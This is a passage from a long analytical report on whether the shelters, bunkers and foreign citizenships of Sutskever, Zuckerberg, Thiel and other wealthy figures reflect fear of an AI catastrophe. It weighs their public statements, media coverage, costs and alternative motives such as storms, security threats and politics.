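Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI seems to have confirmed, denied or explained the remark. Hetzner and Ivanova asked both for comment when the excerpt came out and got no reply, though they asked outside normal working hours. Sutskever rarely speaks to journalists. When Perrigo profiled him for *TIME* in 2024, in *Ilya Sutskever*, a spokesperson declined an interview, saying he was in "Monk Mode—heads down in the lab".

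Lawyers have had two opportunities to ask Sutskever about the bunker. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains no question about it, but includes only a few dozen of the session's more than 350 pages. In those pages, the lawyers mostly asked about Altman's firing and Sutskever's shares. When asked why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

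In his deposition, more than two years after the meeting, Sutskever again talked about AGI as a source of political power. He said that the person in charge of it would most likely be someone very good at acquiring and using power, and that it would be hard for anyone resembling a saint to get the job. He compared it to choosing between politicians and asked, "Who is going to be the head of the state?" Someone who thinks of AGI this way could easily expect governments to want it.

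The case went to trial in 2026, and Sutskever testified for about an hour on 11 May. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) focuses on his evidence that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* adds that he owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and called the Superalignment team's work the most important at the company "for the long term". Neither article mentions a bunker, but that doesn't suggest Hao's account is wrong, because the trial was about whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk and the lawyers had little reason to raise the subject.

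Sutskever also gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an interview of more than an hour and a half in November 2025, six months after the excerpt appeared. Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* divides the interview into ten chapters, on subjects such as how models learn, Safe Superintelligence's strategy, and alignment. None is about protecting researchers. Sutskever did remark that everything happening in AI seemed "straight out of science fiction".

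### How it became a "doomsday bunker"

*The Atlantic* originally put the bunker quotation in its headline, although most of the excerpt was about Altman's firing. Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman* links to a version whose headline doesn't mention the bunker. Other outlets focused on the bunker, and several reported a different purpose for it.

The headline on Hetzner and Ivanova's article says that Sutskever planned a "doomsday bunker" for the day when machines become smarter than people. A reader who saw only the headline would assume that he wanted to hide from the machines, but Hetzner and Ivanova correctly explain in the article that he was worried about governments.

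Other articles left governments out altogether. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* follows the line about building a bunker directly with the line about entry being optional, omitting Hao's explanation between them. A writer collecting striking quotations would probably have skipped the explanation because it was a paraphrase. Al-Sibai also writes that two other people present for the exchange confirmed the remark, which makes the sourcing sound stronger than it is.

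Once the reason was left out, the "rapture" quotation a few lines later could take its place. NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan For AGI Apocalypse Revealed* says that the bunker would protect top researchers from an end-of-the-world "rapture" triggered by AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence* also says the researchers would take cover from a rapture. Both articles combine Sutskever's proposal with his colleague's description of his beliefs, which gives the bunker a motive that Hao doesn't report.

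VICE's *OpenAI's Top Scientists Wanted to 'Build a Bunker' Before Releasing AGI* attributes one scientist's idea to several in its headline, and compares the bunker to the vaults that shelter people from nuclear war in the *Fallout* games. It ends with the joke "At least he'll always have his bunker," which, taken literally, implies that the bunker exists.

### Weighing the motives

Fear of upheaval around AI best explains Sutskever's remark, and is enough to explain it if Hao's summary of his reasoning is accurate. He expected people to fight over AGI and wanted to protect the scientists who made it. Among the well-known cases, his is the clearest example of this fear.

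Fear of AI itself explains the bunker less well, even though Sutskever plainly had that fear. The statement he signed and the team he started are evidence that he was afraid of a rogue system, and the bunker adds almost nothing to it. The bunker would be stronger evidence if he had also talked about hiding from the AI, but the only support for that comes from articles that left out his stated reason.

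General disaster preparation hardly explains Sutskever's proposal. Altman had named a virus and nuclear war among his reasons for preparing, but Sutskever mentioned no disaster unrelated to AGI, and he was proposing to protect a company's staff rather than himself or his family. Ordinary motives explain the proposal slightly better, because companies routinely guard valuable employees and trade secrets. A firm that expected spies might sensibly build a secure laboratory, and "bunker" could be a dramatic name for one.

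The remark shows that Sutskever took AGI seriously enough to imagine states threatening people to get it, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was. He could have held this view while expecting AGI to turn out very well, since governments would want a system that worked as intended even more than one that didn't.

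## Mark Zuckerberg's underground shelter on Kauai

Mark Zuckerberg has said little about his shelter on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, but planning documents describe it in some detail. Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models. No other head of an AI company is publicly known to have a larger shelter. He has also been one of the calmest of these leaders about AI, so his case is useful for testing whether leaders who have shelters also tend to fear the technology.

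### What the planning documents contain

Guthrie Scrimgeour, a former reporter for Kauai's local newspaper, used to live about ten minutes from the site. He said in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Investigative reporter delves into Mark Zuckerberg's land holdings on Kauaʻi* (2025) that hundreds of people seemed to be working there and that all had to sign nondisclosure agreements. He filed a public records request to find out what they were building, and WIRED published his investigation in December 2023.

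Zuckerberg had bought his first land on the island in 2014. Roberts (2017) gives the size as 700 acres, while Kauai Now (2021) puts it at 750. In 2021 he paid $53 million for nearly 600 more acres, including a working cattle ranch. Another purchase that December brought the estate, which he calls Koolau Ranch, to about 1,400 acres.

The plans showed more than a dozen buildings with at least 30 bedrooms, according to a news report that Inbox.lv reposted. A tunnel connects the two main mansions and branches off to an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet. The shelter has an escape hatch and a metal door filled with concrete, a type common in bomb shelters. It was to have its own energy and food supplies. Homes & Property's *Mark Zuckerberg’s controversial £212 million Hawai’i compound* also mentions a water supply and food from the ranch.

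The compound was only partly finished in December 2023, so much of this was still a plan. But the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Hawaii compound includes a 5,000 sq. ft. underground shelter* (2023) described the shelter as "packed with its own food and energy supplies", as if it were already stocked. Scrimgeour spoke of it in the present tense in 2025, and Zuckerberg has acknowledged having a shelter, so he has probably built it by now, though its contents are unknown.

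### How much of the money went on the shelter

Published prices for the compound differ mainly because some leave out the land. Morris (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s reported $100 million compound in Hawaii*, used $100 million, while most other outlets used $270 million. Glitter Magazine's *From Facebook to Bunker* divides the $270 million into about $100 million for construction and $170 million for land.

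Early in 2025 Zuckerberg bought another 962 acres of ranch land, bringing his holdings on Kauai to more than 2,300 acres. Ngo (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg adds 1,000 acres to Hawaii estate* that the land sold for more than $65 million, according to a source close to the sale. By July Scrimgeour thought the whole project had probably cost over $300 million. He described dozens of structures, including a gym, several pools and saucer-shaped tree houses, and the plans had enough bedrooms for more than 100 people.

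None of these figures is for the shelter, whose price is not public, but other luxury building work allows a rough estimate. In *California's ultrarich are building hidden mansions beneath L.A* (Botros, 2024), a Los Angeles housebuilder says a 2,000-square-foot basement might cost about $1.5 million. At that rate, the shelter's 5,000 square feet would cost $3.75 million. The tunnel, door, power supply and remote island location would add to that, and another designer told Botros that some basements cost tens of millions of dollars.

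Most of the $270 million bought land and houses, and the shelter probably accounts for a small part of it. It is a tiny part of Zuckerberg's fortune, which in 2025 was about a thousand times the $270 million. Headlines that mention the bunker and the total price together can give readers the impression that he spent hundreds of millions of dollars on surviving a disaster.

### Zuckerberg's own description

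In December 2024 Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Zuckerberg what he was worried about and whether he knew something "that we don't", according to HuffPost's *Mark Zuckerberg Downplays 'Doomsday Bunker' In Hawaii As A 'Little Shelter'*. He answered, "No, I think that's just like a little shelter," and compared it to a basement.

"Little" understates the size of the shelter, which is more than twice as large as the average American family home (Fortune, 2024). It is small compared with the estate's mansions, though. Scrimgeour likened their floor area to that of a football field, which is more than ten times the size of the shelter. "Basement" is accurate in that the shelter is underground, but it leaves out the features that made people curious, such as the blast-resistant door.

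Zuckerberg's representatives have mostly talked about the land. In 2021 a spokesman told reporters that Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, were ranching, farming sustainably and protecting wildlife there. In 2025 his representatives told Scrimgeour that the family had fallen in love with the island, and that an earlier developer had planned around 80 luxury homes on the property. These are believable reasons for owning a ranch on Kauai, but they don't explain the concrete-filled door.

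### Storms on Kauai

A shelter on Kauai could simply be for hurricanes. Hurricane Iniki crossed the island in 1992, caused $3.1 billion in damage and killed seven people across the state. In 2018 about 50 inches of rain fell in 24 hours. Big Island Now's *Kaua‘i supports disaster-proof domes at debut public meeting* reports on Jill Lowry's campaign to build concrete domes that could shelter 1,500 people. Lowry, who runs a community park on the island's North Shore, told residents that the existing shelters would be inadequate even in a category one hurricane, the weakest kind. She was trying to raise $24 million at the time, and the county was still checking how strong its 17 potential shelters were.

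Scrimgeour called Zuckerberg's room a "storm shelter" in his radio interview, and most of its features would suit one. A heavy door stops flying debris, and a second exit helps if a fallen tree blocks the first. Hawaii imports most of its food and fuel, so people there need their own supplies if a hurricane closes the port and brings down power lines. Even the size is reasonable for such a large estate. If 100 people took refuge in 5,000 square feet, each would have about 50 square feet.

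Tsunamis are a much weaker explanation. People escape them by going uphill, and an underground room near the shore might flood. Heavy rain could also flood it, so someone worried only about storms might have preferred a strong building above ground, like Lowry's domes. A hurricane shelter doesn't need to resist a blast, although a door heavy enough for one purpose would often work for the other.

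The storm explanation doesn't rule out worries about other disasters. Once Zuckerberg had decided to build a hurricane shelter, making it useful in a war or a pandemic would have cost him little extra.

### Basements in other expensive houses

Large underground rooms are common in very expensive Californian houses. Botros describes basements with cinemas, bowling alleys and nightclubs. One builder told her that about half of the 20 or so homes his company was building in Los Angeles would have a basement fitted out as living space. A designer said his firm had installed secret doors and spiral staircases leading to emergency bunkers, and an estate agent said that in the city's wealthiest neighbourhoods "it's luxurious to have a bunker". These people sell or design such houses and may exaggerate the fashion, but their clients are mostly rich Angelenos with no special knowledge of AI.

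Zuckerberg has more underground space in Palo Alto than the Kauai plans showed. The Irish Times' *For years this neighbourhood was the dream* (2025), first published in the *New York Times*, reports that the basements his neighbours call bunkers total 7,000 square feet.

The Palo Alto project began long before the current boom in AI. In 2016 Zuckerberg asked the city for permission to demolish four houses next to his own and replace them with smaller ones that had big basements. Reisinger (2016), in *Is Mark Zuckerberg Building a Panic House Near His Home?*, thought the planning papers pointed to something "a bit better than a panic room". A city board rejected the application, but Zuckerberg did the work anyway, one or two houses at a time.

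Zuckerberg's underground room on Kauai is probably meant to protect people from something. Limited space can't be the reason he built underground, because he had 1,400 acres and could have put a storeroom or a cinema almost anywhere. Limited space does explain the basements of rich Palo Alto residents fairly well, because the city's zoning rules restrict how much they can build above ground.

The secrecy around the Kauai estate is weaker evidence than it seems that Zuckerberg expects a catastrophe, because he is also secretive about buying ordinary houses. Neighbours in Palo Alto said he usually makes sellers sign nondisclosure agreements, and he buys through companies with names such as Pine Burrow and Seed Breeze.

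Zuckerberg's latest big purchase, in early 2026, was a waterfront mansion on Indian Creek Island, near Miami, which is a poor place to sit out a catastrophe. Newspapers call the island the "Billionaire Bunker" because of its guards and gate. *Mark Zuckerberg is joining Jeff Bezos in Miami’s billionaire bunker* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a man-made island of 300 acres with a golf course, a private police force and a single gated bridge. *Lavish photos show Mark Zuckerberg's secretive new $170m hideout* (Ruiz, 2026) links the move to a proposed Californian tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth, which would cost him more than $13 billion.

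The Florida house cost $170 million, more than all of Zuckerberg's construction on Kauai had cost by the end of 2023. He also owns a $23 million mansion in Washington, D.C., and two adjoining estates at Lake Tahoe that cost $59 million. He buys large, private houses in several places, and most of them have no obvious connection to survival.

### Threats against him

A strong room would also protect Zuckerberg from people who want to hurt him, a danger he has more reason to worry about than most executives. Meta (2026) says in its annual proxy statement to shareholders that every review of his security has found specific threats to him. It explains that because he is "synonymous with Meta", people who are angry with the company become angry with him.

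In 2025 Meta paid about $8.5 million for security at Mark Zuckerberg's homes and on his personal travel, and gave him a separate $14 million allowance to protect himself and his family. The total of $22.5 million was slightly lower than in either of the two previous years. He can use the allowance for "residential improvements", which could include a safe room, but Meta doesn't say whether any of it went to Kauai.

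No other large technology company reports spending nearly as much as Meta to protect its chief executive. *Meta spends more guarding Mark Zuckerberg than Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon* (Smith, 2025) gives 2024 figures of $6.8 million for the head of Alphabet (Google's parent company), $3.5 million for Nvidia's and $1.4 million for Apple's. Its figure for Zuckerberg, more than $27 million, seems to include about $2.6 million for private flights. Meta's programme also covers his family and homes, so the gap is partly due to differences in what each company counts.

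If anger about AI were the main danger, the heads of Alphabet and Nvidia should need similar protection, because their companies are at least as important to AI as Meta. The cost of protecting Zuckerberg was already high in 2023 and has not risen much since. People have been angry with him for years about privacy, mental health and politics, and on Kauai about land. At the end of 2016 he sued hundreds of people who had inherited shares in parts of his estate. The Inertia's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Growing Kauai Estate Is Built on a Burial Ground* reports that the land he bought in 2025 contains the graves of a local man's ancestors.

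Smith says that security spending across the industry rose partly because Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was killed in December 2024. WIRED had described the shelter a year earlier, so the killing can't have been the original reason for building it.

The threat of an attack explains some parts of the shelter better than others. A tunnel lets the family reach safety without going outside, a heavy door keeps an intruder out, and a hatch provides a second way out. But someone hiding from a kidnapper needs to hold out only for minutes or hours, until guards or the police arrive. Independent energy and food supplies are more useful if help might take days or weeks, as it could after a hurricane. Backup power alone is weak evidence that an owner expects a catastrophe, because *The Pentagon and Britain are bracing for the power to go out* (Lake, 2026) reports that some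 Miami buyers now refuse to consider a house without a generator.

### What he has said about AI

Zuckerberg was dismissing fears of AI when Altman still listed AI among his reasons for prepping. In 2016 Zuckerberg wrote that the idea of AI as a huge danger seemed "far-fetched" to him and that disasters from disease or violence were much more likely. In a live broadcast in July 2017, he said that he was optimistic and that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible". He did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed.

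His later statements are more careful. In July 2024 he published a letter defending the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and change them. He accepted that an AI system might do harm its operators never intended, including the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios". He argued that open models should be safer in this respect because more people can inspect them. A year later, in an essay on what he calls personal superintelligence, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

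He still sounds much less worried than his rivals. In Meta's first-quarter results, he said the company was on track to deliver "personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta, 2026). In the second-quarter results, released in July, he said he was "optimistic about the potential ahead" (Meta, 2026). These remarks are weak evidence of what he believes, because few chief executives would discuss human extinction in an earnings release. His statements from 2016 and 2017 are better evidence, because he volunteered them, years before Meta had a chatbot to sell.

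Zuckerberg's 2016 remark also suggests a motive for the shelter. Someone who thinks disease and violence are more likely than an AI disaster could reasonably want a remote room with a strong door and its own food. He has never publicly connected the remark to Kauai, but what he has said about AI is consistent with general disaster preparation rather than fear of AI.

### If the least worried leader has the largest shelter

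In the well-documented cases so far, the industry leaders who are more afraid of AI seem to have less protection. If that fear were their main reason for building shelters, we would expect the opposite. Sutskever started a team to keep AI under control, and there is no sign of his bunker. Altman has called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and says he has some reinforced basements. Zuckerberg called the danger far-fetched and planned a shelter the size of two houses. Wealth fits this pattern better than fear does, since Zuckerberg is far richer than either of the others, but three people are too few to establish a trend.

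Zuckerberg may be hiding his fear for commercial reasons, because he would find it hard to defend giving powerful models away if he said AI might kill everyone. But if a shelter proves fear whether its owner sounds alarmed or calm, nothing the owner says can count against the theory that he built it out of fear. The theory would need separate support, such as a colleague's account of what he says in private, or a change to the shelter's design soon after an advance in AI. It isn't clear when he added the shelter to the plans, so he may have done so after his views became more cautious. The 2014 land purchase and the 2016 Palo Alto basements came before that change.

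If Zuckerberg sincerely doesn't fear an AI catastrophe, his shelter also makes other people's shelters weaker evidence that they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the very rich people who fear an AI catastrophe build shelters, and only 5% of those who don't fear one. A shelter is then strong evidence of fear, with a likelihood ratio of 10. If 25% of the unafraid build them too, the ratio falls to 2. One case can't establish the true percentage among the unafraid, but Zuckerberg's is a reason to doubt that it is close to zero.

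## Peter Thiel's citizenship and land in New Zealand

Peter Thiel's reputation as a prepper comes from his New Zealand citizenship, obtained in 2011, and from a lakeside farm there on which he has never managed to build. Nobody has documented a shelter belonging to him. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was an early backer of DeepMind and OpenAI. He has changed his public position on the dangers of AI, so his purchases can be compared with his opinions over time.

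### How he became a citizen

Thiel applied for New Zealand citizenship in January 2011. A permanent resident normally has to spend about 1,350 days in the country over five years to qualify, and Thiel had spent 12, according to the NZ Herald's *US billionaire Peter Thiel winds down NZ business interests, deregisters Valar Ventures*. The minister responsible, Nathan Guy, approved the application that June under an exceptional-circumstances clause, and Thiel took his oath in August at the New Zealand consulate in Santa Monica, California. The Department of Internal Affairs' *New Zealand Citizenship of Mr Peter Thiel* (2017) reports only 92 such approvals from 2012 to 2016, out of roughly 30,000 citizenship applications a year.

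The public learned of Thiel's citizenship in January 2017, when the Herald looked into his land. The government then released 145 pages from his application. Fortune (2017) reported that Thiel had told officials no other country "aligns more with my view of the future" and had praised New Zealand's stability and "non-corrupt culture". The public broadcaster RNZ (2017) reported that he asked for an exemption on the grounds that his work as an entrepreneur and philanthropist made it in the public interest. He also wrote that it would give him "great pride" to make his citizenship known. The opposition politician Iain Lees-Galloway replied that he couldn't have been that proud, because nobody knew for six years (quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Billionaire 'concealed NZ citizenship'*).

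Thiel had business in New Zealand, where he had bought shares in the accounting software firm Xero at about $1 each that later rose above $90. But NBR, a business newspaper, found it hard to see why he wanted a passport, since local companies would have taken his money anyway and the authorities had readily approved similar land purchases by foreigners. Officials noted in the file that he did not live in New Zealand and did not intend to.

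Citizenship mainly gave Thiel a permanent right to enter New Zealand and stay there. That would be valuable in a disaster, but also if he fell out with the American government, or wanted to give up his American citizenship for tax reasons and needed another passport first. The released documents contain no mention of disasters by Thiel to officials, but this is weak evidence that he wasn't thinking about them. He had to persuade officials that New Zealand would benefit from having him, and a wish to hide there would not have helped.

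### The farm and the lodge

In 2015 Thiel's company Second Star paid NZ$13.5 million for 193 hectares at Damper Bay, about 7 km from the town of Wānaka. As a citizen, he didn't need the approval that foreign buyers must get. The land was a vacant farm, and he didn't announce plans for it until 2021. The NZ Herald reported that the plans included an 885-square-metre guest lodge and a private four-bedroom house with a pool.

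Independent commissioners acting for the local council rejected the project in 2022 because the "large, very long building" would be too visible from a public walking track and would dominate a protected landscape. Second Star appealed, but the Environment Court rejected the amended plans in 2024, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Lodge’s fate sealed as Thiel appeal fails*. The company did not appeal further to the High Court, and newspapers took this to mean that Thiel had given up. In RNZ's *Reports Peter Thiel has abandoned plans for luxury Wānaka lodge 'speculation'* (2024), Julian Haworth, of a local environmental society that had followed the case, called that "pure speculation" because Second Star had not withdrawn its application. The land was still undeveloped in February 2025.

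The lodge was to be partly underground, with a grass roof, probably to hide a 330-metre-long building in famous scenery rather than to serve as a bunker. It was to have room for 30 guests and a meditation retreat, and walkers would have passed close by. Press accounts of the plans mention nothing like the concrete-filled door on Kauai. Thiel also left the farm empty for six years before proposing anything, which would be strange if he had bought it for an emergency he expected soon.

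### Who called it a refuge

The idea that Thiel meant to wait out a disaster in New Zealand comes mainly from people other than Thiel. The best evidence is Altman's plan, published in 2016, to fly with him to his house there in a pandemic. This was presumably the house in Queenstown that Thiel bought in 2011, since the farm had no house. Altman was a friend and expected to go with him, so they had probably discussed the plan.

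Journalists have made stronger claims with less evidence. Days before Thiel's citizenship became public, the *New Yorker* described New Zealand as a refuge for rich Americans. Fortune (2017) noted that the article named Thiel as a client of an estate agent who served the super-rich. The Intercept (2017) soon cited the *New Yorker* for the claim that he "hopes to safely ride out the apocalypse" in New Zealand.

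The writer Mark O'Connell offered a more political explanation in a 2018 essay. He connected Thiel's interest in the country to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that Thiel admires. The book predicted that technology would weaken governments and let the rich choose where to live and which laws to live under, and it recommended New Zealand. A reader who took that advice would want citizenship whether or not he expected a catastrophe.

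### What Thiel says he fears

From 2006 Thiel was a major donor to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researched the danger of AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Thiel was still associated with AI safety when he became a citizen, and in 2015, the year he bought the farm, he was among the donors who pledged money to OpenAI, which promised to develop AI safely. Fear of AI could therefore have been a motive for seeking citizenship and buying the land. But he was also funding research on ageing and a project to build independent cities at sea, so his donations to AI safety could have come from a general interest in radical ideas about the future.

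Thiel has since turned against people who warn about AI. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025). In Christian teaching, the Antichrist deceives and rules the world before it ends. Thiel imagines him as a leader who takes power by promising to protect people from disaster, and who halts technological progress to do it.

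Thiel names fairly standard disasters. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account by his friend and former colleague Lonsdale, lists AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, Thiel said that people's default answer to such risks is "one-world governance", and that a totalitarian world state should count as a danger too. He seems to fear such a state more than the other dangers. He was fairly calm about AI in that interview, comparing its likely importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s.

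Thiel criticised efforts to slow AI more harshly in 2026. Common Dreams reported that, at a summer event in Aspen, he argued that slowing AI would let China win and that the pope, who had called for strict regulation, was in effect "working for the Chinese communists". In Nashville that autumn, he said that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, writes that he presents efforts to rein in AI as a path to centralised control.

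Remote land is a poor answer to that fear, because a world government would also govern New Zealand. Thiel seems to know that distance offers limited protection from AI too. In the 2025 interview, he told a story in which Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that he was making humanity an interplanetary species. Hassabis answered that his AI could follow Musk to Mars. If Thiel accepts that point, he can't expect a farm near Wānaka to protect him much.

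### The refuge in a real disaster

The Covid-19 pandemic was close to the emergency in Altman's plan. In March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents, and did not fully reopen until mid-2022. By the end of 2021 Covid had killed about 50 people there and more than 800,000 in the United States. The country was about as good a refuge as its admirers had hoped for people who were already inside.

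During the pandemic, New Zealand generally let citizens enter but not foreigners, even those who owned a house there. Altman's friendship with Thiel, a citizen, would not have entitled him to enter, so he would have needed an exemption. Even citizens had to spend two weeks in a guarded hotel, and there were so few rooms that many waited months for one. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the booking system had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to return.

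Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, was one of the few foreigners who got in. In January 2021 his child fell ill in Fiji and needed hospital treatment, and New Zealand admitted them on medical grounds. Page had already applied for residence under a category that required him to invest NZ$10 million in the country, but officials could not complete the application while he was abroad. They approved it within weeks of his arrival.

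Unlike Page, Thiel was a New Zealand citizen, but he apparently made little use of his citizenship. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he was thinking of leaving California. Hetzner (2024), in *Peter Thiel tells Joe Rogan his next move is either to Nashville*, notes that he had spent the previous four winters at his home in Miami. New Zealand's border was closed during two of those winters. In December 2021, with the border still closed, he sold his Queenstown house, which the Herald described as rarely used.

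Covid was much less dangerous to a man in his early fifties than the engineered virus Altman had described, and Thiel may be keeping New Zealand for something worse. He could also have made visits that nobody reported. Still, a person who was very afraid of pandemics would probably have gone to New Zealand during Covid, and would have been less likely to sell his only house there during the pandemic.

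### The move to Argentina

In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Thiel had bought a mansion in one of the most exclusive districts of Buenos Aires, met President Javier Milei, temporarily moved his family to Argentina and enrolled his children in a local school. Two people familiar with his thinking said he was considering making Argentina another "Plan B", according to The Spinoff's *God no longer defend Peter Thiel, please* (2026), which quotes the report at length.

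Thiel has a house in Buenos Aires, but it is less clear whether he has settled there. González (2026) watched the mansion for a week for the magazine *Noticias* and reported in *A Peter Thiel no le anda el timbre* that by June there were rumours he was already leaving. In August, La Nación's *La mansión de US$12 millones de Peter Thiel en Buenos Aires* (2026) described him as a visitor staying for two months. By early October he was lecturing in Nashville.

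The link to AI appears to be the *Times*'s own interpretation. The Spectator quotes the newspaper as writing that Argentina "also fits as a potential escape hatch" from nuclear war and runaway AI, two risks Thiel has publicly warned about. This does not establish why he went. The part about nuclear war has some support from his circle. Schurter, in *Techmilliardär Peter Thiel flüchtet vor dem Weltuntergang?*, reports that the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky, an associate of Thiel's, owns a ranch near Mendoza that he regards as a possible shelter in a third world war. Thiel himself has bought land in neighbouring Uruguay, but Schurter mentions a bunker there only as speculation by observers.

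The mansion is in the middle of a capital city, which makes it an odd place to hide. Jucan (2026) reported in *Mutarea unui celebru miliardar tech în America de Sud a dat naștere* that dozens of protesters gathered outside it in September.

Tax explains part of the move. The Spinoff links Thiel's renewed interest in an escape to California's proposed 5% tax on billionaires, which would cost him about $1.45 billion based on Forbes's estimate that he owns $29 billion. But the proposal covered people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so moving to Argentina in the spring would have come too late to avoid it. The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live, and Thiel could have escaped Californian taxes by living in Miami. Milei's politics probably mattered more, because he is a libertarian who wants to shrink the state and Thiel has spent decades looking for places with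 less government.

### A habit of collecting countries

Thiel was born in Germany and became an American, then a New Zealander. In 2022 he was reportedly seeking a Maltese passport, and Schurter writes that he now has one. He has kept seeking citizenships as technology, American politics and his own opinions have changed. This looks most like an ordinary political desire to keep any single government from having too much power over him, though a very expensive one to act on. That explains the secret citizenship better than a liking for New Zealand does, since he has spent so little time there. The lodge, though, could have been just a luxury retreat in a beautiful place.

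General disaster preparation is the next best explanation. Altman's plan is good evidence that the two friends had at least talked about using Thiel's house in a pandemic. A New Zealand passport is useful in a pandemic or a war as well as under a hostile government, so Thiel may never have separated these reasons.

There is much weaker evidence that fear of AI itself motivated him. That fear could have influenced the purchases of 2011 and 2015, when he was close to people who took the danger very seriously, but nobody has produced a statement from him making that connection. He was still looking for backup countries in 2026, after years of mocking people who share the fear. Because he has sought them both while funding research on AI risk and while denouncing it, his behavior is about as likely if he fears an AI catastrophe as if he doesn't, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

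Thiel's recent fear about AI is that people will react to it with regulation, which he thinks could grow into a world government. He might want to live under a president who would resist that. This could have added to Argentina's appeal, but it can't easily explain New Zealand, where he became a citizen more than a decade before governments began seriously debating how to control advanced AI.

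## Wealthy preppers in 2017 and the general public

Many people with no role in AI development also buy remote land and store food. The more common this is, the weaker the same purchases are as evidence that Altman, Zuckerberg or Thiel expects an AI catastrophe. The best-known reporting on wealthy preppers is Evan Osnos's article "Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich", which the *New Yorker* published in January 2017, almost six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Osnos discussed it that month with the radio host Terry Gross in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*.

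Osnos told Gross that he found the subject by chance. He sat next to the chief executive of a technology company on a plane and asked what story about Silicon Valley nobody was writing. The executive told him to look into survivalism, and warned that he wouldn't find much about it in public.

### What they had and what they feared

Steve Huffman, the chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, had eye surgery partly so he would no longer need glasses or contact lenses, which might be hard to replace in a crisis. He also had food, guns, ammunition and a couple of motorcycles for leaving town quickly. He worried less about any particular disaster, such as an earthquake or a pandemic, than about the temporary collapse of government that might follow.

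Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 presidential campaign. He took generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition there. His fear was political. He thought a society could descend into chaos once it lost its "founding myth", which Osnos explained as the shared belief that American institutions work and are worth taking part in.

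Tim Chang, an investor at the venture capital firm Mayfield Fund, described dinners where he and others in Silicon Valley compared backup plans. Some were buying cryptocurrency, and others wanted second passports or holiday homes abroad that could also serve as refuges. Chang kept suitcases packed for his family in case of a civil war or a giant earthquake in California.

People in finance were making similar preparations. The head of one investment firm told Osnos that he kept a helicopter fuelled and had an underground bunker with filtered air. Robert Johnson, who had worked for George Soros's hedge fund, knew of fund managers who were buying farms and airstrips in places like New Zealand. After Donald Trump won the election, a friend at a hedge fund called Justin Kan, who co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch, and argued that a home overseas would be very valuable if Trump turned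 out to be a dictator.

Many Americans who weren't wealthy also considered moving to New Zealand. In the two days after the 2016 election, 14 times as many Americans visited a New Zealand government website to ask about citizenship as on the same days a month earlier, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Osnos also spent a night at the Survival Condo Project, a block of luxury flats in a former nuclear missile silo from 1961, a couple of hours north of Wichita, Kansas. Its developer, Larry Hall, spent about $20 million converting the silo and charged about $3 million for a full apartment or $1.5 million for half of one. The building has room for 75 people, with wind turbines, farmed fish and vegetables grown without soil. Screens replace windows, and one prospective buyer wanted hers to show the view from her home in New York. Hall said he had sold every unit except his own. One owner, a property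 developer from Florida, told Osnos he was worried about social conflict in America.

### How often AI came up

None of the people above gave AI as the reason for their preparations. In the *Fresh Air* interview, Osnos mentioned AI in only one of his answers about survivalists, when he said that people in Silicon Valley expected driverless cars and trucks to create tension between workers who lost their jobs and the people responsible for the technology. He didn't mention anyone who feared that an AI system itself would attack people.

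Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, told Osnos that his peers worried about "the pitchforks", meaning a larger and angrier version of Occupy, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality. Reid Hoffman had heard similar worries and wondered whether the country would turn against the wealthy or against technological innovation. Fear of upheaval around AI was therefore already common in Silicon Valley in 2017, and it was closely tied to older fears about the gap between rich and poor.

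This count is limited because Osnos chose whom to interview and was writing about survivalism rather than AI, so someone who privately feared hostile AI may not have mentioned it. Altman had named an AI attack as one of his three scenarios a few months earlier. AI was also far less capable then, and people who buy refuges now may have reasons that few had in 2017.

But the count does show that wealthy people stored weapons, bought remote land and paid millions for underground flats without any apparent fear of an AI takeover. If an AI executive does the same today, other reasons could explain it just as well.

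### Hoffman's guess about billionaires

The most quoted number from Osnos's article is Hoffman's guess that "fifty-plus per cent" of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", in the form of a hideaway in the United States or abroad.

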